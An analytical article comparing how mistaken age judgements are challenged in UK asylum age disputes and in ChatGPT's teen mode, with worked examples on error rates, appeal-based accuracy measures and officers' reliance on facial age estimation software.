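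The lower test does not guarantee quick protection. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FMR -v- Derby City Council (anonymity order)*, a judge postponed the decision in order to hear oral argument, although the claimant, by his own account, would turn 18 within about a month. In an earlier order, *CNY -v- Derby City Council (anonymity order)* (2025), the judge postponed a decision on temporary care for someone who said he was 16, and warned that overturning the social workers' judgement "will not be easy".

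No official success rate exists for these cases. The Home Office's statistics omit court rulings, and lawyers tend to publicise the cases they win. Garden Court Chambers' *Local Authority recognises age of Ethiopian child seeking asylum following judicial review* (2025) reports that a council accepted a teenager's age after he challenged its two-hour enquiry. Garden Court Chambers' *Home Office concedes age dispute challenge and accepts child refugee wrongly assessed* describes a case the Home Office conceded after a criminal court judge made a finding on age. The two cases show that litigation corrects some mistakes, but not how many. Even a count of judgments would miss settled cases.

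### The appeal that Parliament promised

The Nationality and Borders Act 2022 created a right to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which would determine the person's age and assign a date of birth. The tribunal could consider evidence that emerged after the original decision. Ministers had not brought the right into force by late August 2026, according to the Home Office.

The appeal should be simpler than judicial review, and under the Act's supplementary section, *Appeals relating to age assessments*, claimants could ask the tribunal to order a council to support them while they wait. But it would cover only assessments by councils and the Board, not the quick decision at the border, so a teenager whom no social worker has assessed would have nothing to appeal. The appeal would also lapse if the person left the United Kingdom, even if the Home Office had removed them to France.

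### Who never challenges

Of the 1,885 people first assessed as adults in the second half of 2025, 936 had no second assessment on record by April 2026. The way the procedure works gives reason to think that some of these 936 are children.

Frequent moves are one obstacle. UYR lived in three council areas within six weeks of arriving, and Manchester's social workers learned about him only because a nurse alerted them. Local Government Lawyer reported that the Chief Inspector has asked the Home Office to tell councils how many people in their areas had claimed to be children and been judged adults. Councils could use those numbers to gauge the scale of the problem, but they would need names to find the teenagers.

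Young people arrested on arrival have even less chance to complain. The Home Office accepts that swift arrest and detention limit their ability to approach a council. The Board therefore tries to make a short assessment of anyone facing prosecution for an immigration offence whom border officers have judged to be an adult. This is a useful safeguard because the young person doesn't have to find help first. But in some cases, such as those following a death at sea, the assessment may take place after the arrest. The Home Office says staff in removal centres must keep arranging appointments with a free legal advice scheme while a person's age is unresolved.

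Delay also discourages challenges. If a case lasts 14 months, as ARO's did, a 17-year-old will probably be an adult before it ends. A ruling may still affect the person's asylum claim and right to support as a care leaver, but it can't restore a missed year of school.

### An adult in ChatGPT's teen mode

The procedure is much shorter for an adult whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as a teen. OpenAI emails the user and displays a prompt, and the user gives Persona a live selfie, a document or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections, possibly after a short delay.

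The document must be valid, come from a government and show a full name, date of birth and clear photograph. Common examples are passports, driving licences, national identity cards and residence permits. Users may cover the document number. Persona deletes the image within seven days of verification. The government requirement seems to exclude CitizenCard, the cheap photo card that a British ministry suggested for people without passports.

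Only adults moved into teen mode by a new prediction are sure to be offered verification. An adult who typed the wrong birth year at sign-up could therefore have no way to correct it, because users can't edit their date of birth in the settings. A temporary fault has made the verification option appear in the phone apps of people who can't use it.

If the check doesn't show that the user is an adult, ChatGPT may keep the teen protections or restore them. OpenAI doesn't describe a second attempt or a human reviewer. It gives an email address for questions and objections. A person may read the messages, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that person could change the result.

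Users of other services can lose more. If Meta mistakes an adult for a child under 13, that person could miss the notice and lose years of photographs when Meta deletes the account. Adults whom Anthropic mistakes for minors lose access to Claude altogether.

### One estimate in place of another

A passport settles a user's age, but a selfie only replaces a guess based on behaviour with a guess based on a face. The selfie check makes its own mistakes, but it is useful because it uses different evidence. For example, an adult's questions about school exams won't make them look younger.

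Suppose 30 adults and 20 children in teen mode take a selfie to verify their age, and the check mistakes 20% of adults for children and 10% of children for adults. Then 24 adults leave teen mode, and six stay in it unless they can show a document. Two children, whom the software had correctly placed in teen mode, also leave it. OpenAI stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it, so those two may keep the adult version even if their later chats suggest they are children.

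OpenAI could reduce this risk by continuing to predict the age of users who verified with a selfie, and stopping only for those who showed a document. But young-looking adults without documents could then be returned to teen mode repeatedly.

### Why appeals make a service look accurate

Adults who lose access by mistake complain, but teenagers whom the software takes for adults have no reason to. A service that measures its accuracy by successful appeals therefore counts only the first kind of error.

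Suppose a service checks 900 adults and 100 children, and two thirds of the adults it wrongly restricts appeal and win. Its developers then adjust the software to flag fewer accounts.

| Per 1,000 accounts | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Adults wrongly put in teen mode | 45 | 15 |
| Successful appeals | 30 | 10 |
| Children wrongly given the adult version | 12 | 42 |
| Accuracy judged by successful appeals | 97% | 99% |
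| True accuracy | 94.3% | 94.3% |

The service appears to have improved, but it makes exactly as many mistakes as before and misses more than three times as many children. A company that rewarded its engineers for reducing appeals would reward them for this change.

The share of appeals that succeed is misleading in a different way, because it leaves out people who didn't appeal. Before the change, the software flagged 88 children and 45 adults, so 34% of those in teen mode were there by mistake. If the 30 adults who won were the only people to appeal, every appeal succeeded, and treating that as the error rate would mean the software was wrong about everyone it flagged. The 57% reversal rate in British age disputes has the same problem.

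At the border, appeals reveal the more harmful error, treating a child as an adult, because the person with a reason to complain is usually the child. Appeals against a chatbot's age check reveal the less harmful error, treating an adult as a child. The Home Office can therefore learn something about its worst mistakes from complaints, but OpenAI has to look for its worst mistakes itself.

The service could ask a random sample of users in the adult version to prove their age. If 1.4% of those accounts belonged to children, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 140. But children would be the most likely to refuse, and the adults would have to give up some privacy to help measure an error that doesn't affect them. Tests on teenagers whose parents have confirmed their dates of birth would avoid both problems.

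### Would an officer overrule the software?

The Home Office has responded to concerns about facial age estimation by saying that the software only assists and an officer will always make the decision. The press investigation *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks* reports that the department did not answer questions about how it plans to use the technology.

The details matter more than the promise. Suppose officers doubt the ages of 100 children and, on their own, would wrongly judge 30 of them to be adults. Suppose also that the software would put 40 of them above the cut-off, and that its mistakes are independent of the officers' mistakes.

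| How officers use the estimate | Children treated as adults |
|---|---|
| They ignore it | 30 |
| They always follow it | 40 |
| They treat someone as an adult only if they and the software agree | 12 |
| They treat someone as an adult if either they or the software thinks so | 58 |

An officer makes the final decision in all four cases. The software protects children only if officers let its result stop them from treating someone as an adult. It would protect fewer children if the same faces misled both officers and software. Requiring both to agree that someone is an adult would also send more adults to children's services.

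According to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation for child*, the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium warns that immigration officers might defer to age estimates, and wants the estimates to remain advisory. The concern is reasonable, but nobody seems to have published a test of it.

UYR's case suggests how an earlier opinion could influence a later one. Derby's social workers had Bedford's assessment when they reached the same conclusion. Manchester's knew of neither assessment and accepted him as a child. One case proves little, because Derby's social workers may simply have agreed with Bedford's, and Manchester's had a nurse's opinion that supported the opposite conclusion. But officers could easily reduce the risk by recording their own judgement before they see the software's estimate, and then recording whether it changed their minds. The Home Office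 could compare the two records during its trials, and publish how often officers changed their judgement towards the estimate and how often they were right to.

### The right to a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made entirely by software when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such a decision, the person affected can normally explain their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions but kept those safeguards for significant decisions.

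A border decision clearly has serious effects, so the dispute would be about whether a human really made it. An officer who routinely adopted the software's estimate would not be meaningfully involved in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, though that ruling doesn't bind British courts. Jha argues that describing the border software as assistive also keeps it outside most rules for high-risk AI.

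The difficulty is reversed with ChatGPT. No person appears to take part in the prediction, but a few restrictions that most adults can quickly lift may not count as a significant effect. An adult who can't lift them, or whose account a company closes, has a stronger claim. Either way, users can ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data or object to how it uses their data, and OpenAI takes such objections by email.

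### Six tests for an appeal

The cases above suggest that a sound appeal needs notice and reasons, because people can't answer a doubt nobody has explained. It also needs a different kind of evidence, because a second brief look at UYR produced the same answer as the first. Someone must be able to overrule the result when a face or a life story is unusual. ARO's 17-month wait shows why protection can't be left until the end of the process. People without identity documents must have a way to appeal, and outcomes must be published so that outsiders can see which mistakes are found on appeal.

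| Test | UK age decisions | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons | Partly. Social workers must explain their conclusion, but the border officers' reasons in ARO's case were little more than the wording of the rule. | Partly. Users get an email, but no reasons specific to their account. |
| Different evidence | Mostly. A full assessment adds interviews and documents, but a brief one can rest on appearance again. | Yes. A face or document replaces patterns of use. |
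| A person able to overrule | Yes. Social workers and judges can. | OpenAI describes none. |
| Protection while waiting | Partly. Councils and courts can provide care, but some children wait among adults. | Yes for adults, whose accounts stay open with restrictions. |
| A route without ID | Yes. | Partly. Some countries allow a selfie alone, but OpenAI describes no other route if it fails. |
| Published outcomes | Partly. Statistics cover reassessments but not court cases. | No. |

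The British system has better formal rules for correcting mistakes, and it needs them because its mistakes are much more harmful. Its main weakness is that a child may have to wait among adults for the protection it offers. ChatGPT quickly corrects the result for most adults wrongly treated as minors, but it seems to offer no remedy to those who look young and have no accepted document.

OpenAI could afford to have staff review the cases of adults who fail a selfie check and have no identity document. Suppose 3.5 million adults a year try a selfie, 20% fail, and 5% of those have no document. That leaves 35,000 people. If staff spent 15 minutes on each, reading a letter from an employer or a doctor, the work would take 8,750 hours a year, or about five full-time employees. Teenagers pretending to be adults would add to the caseload, perhaps multiplying it many times, and staff would have to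 judge strangers' ages from doubtful papers, much as immigration officials do.
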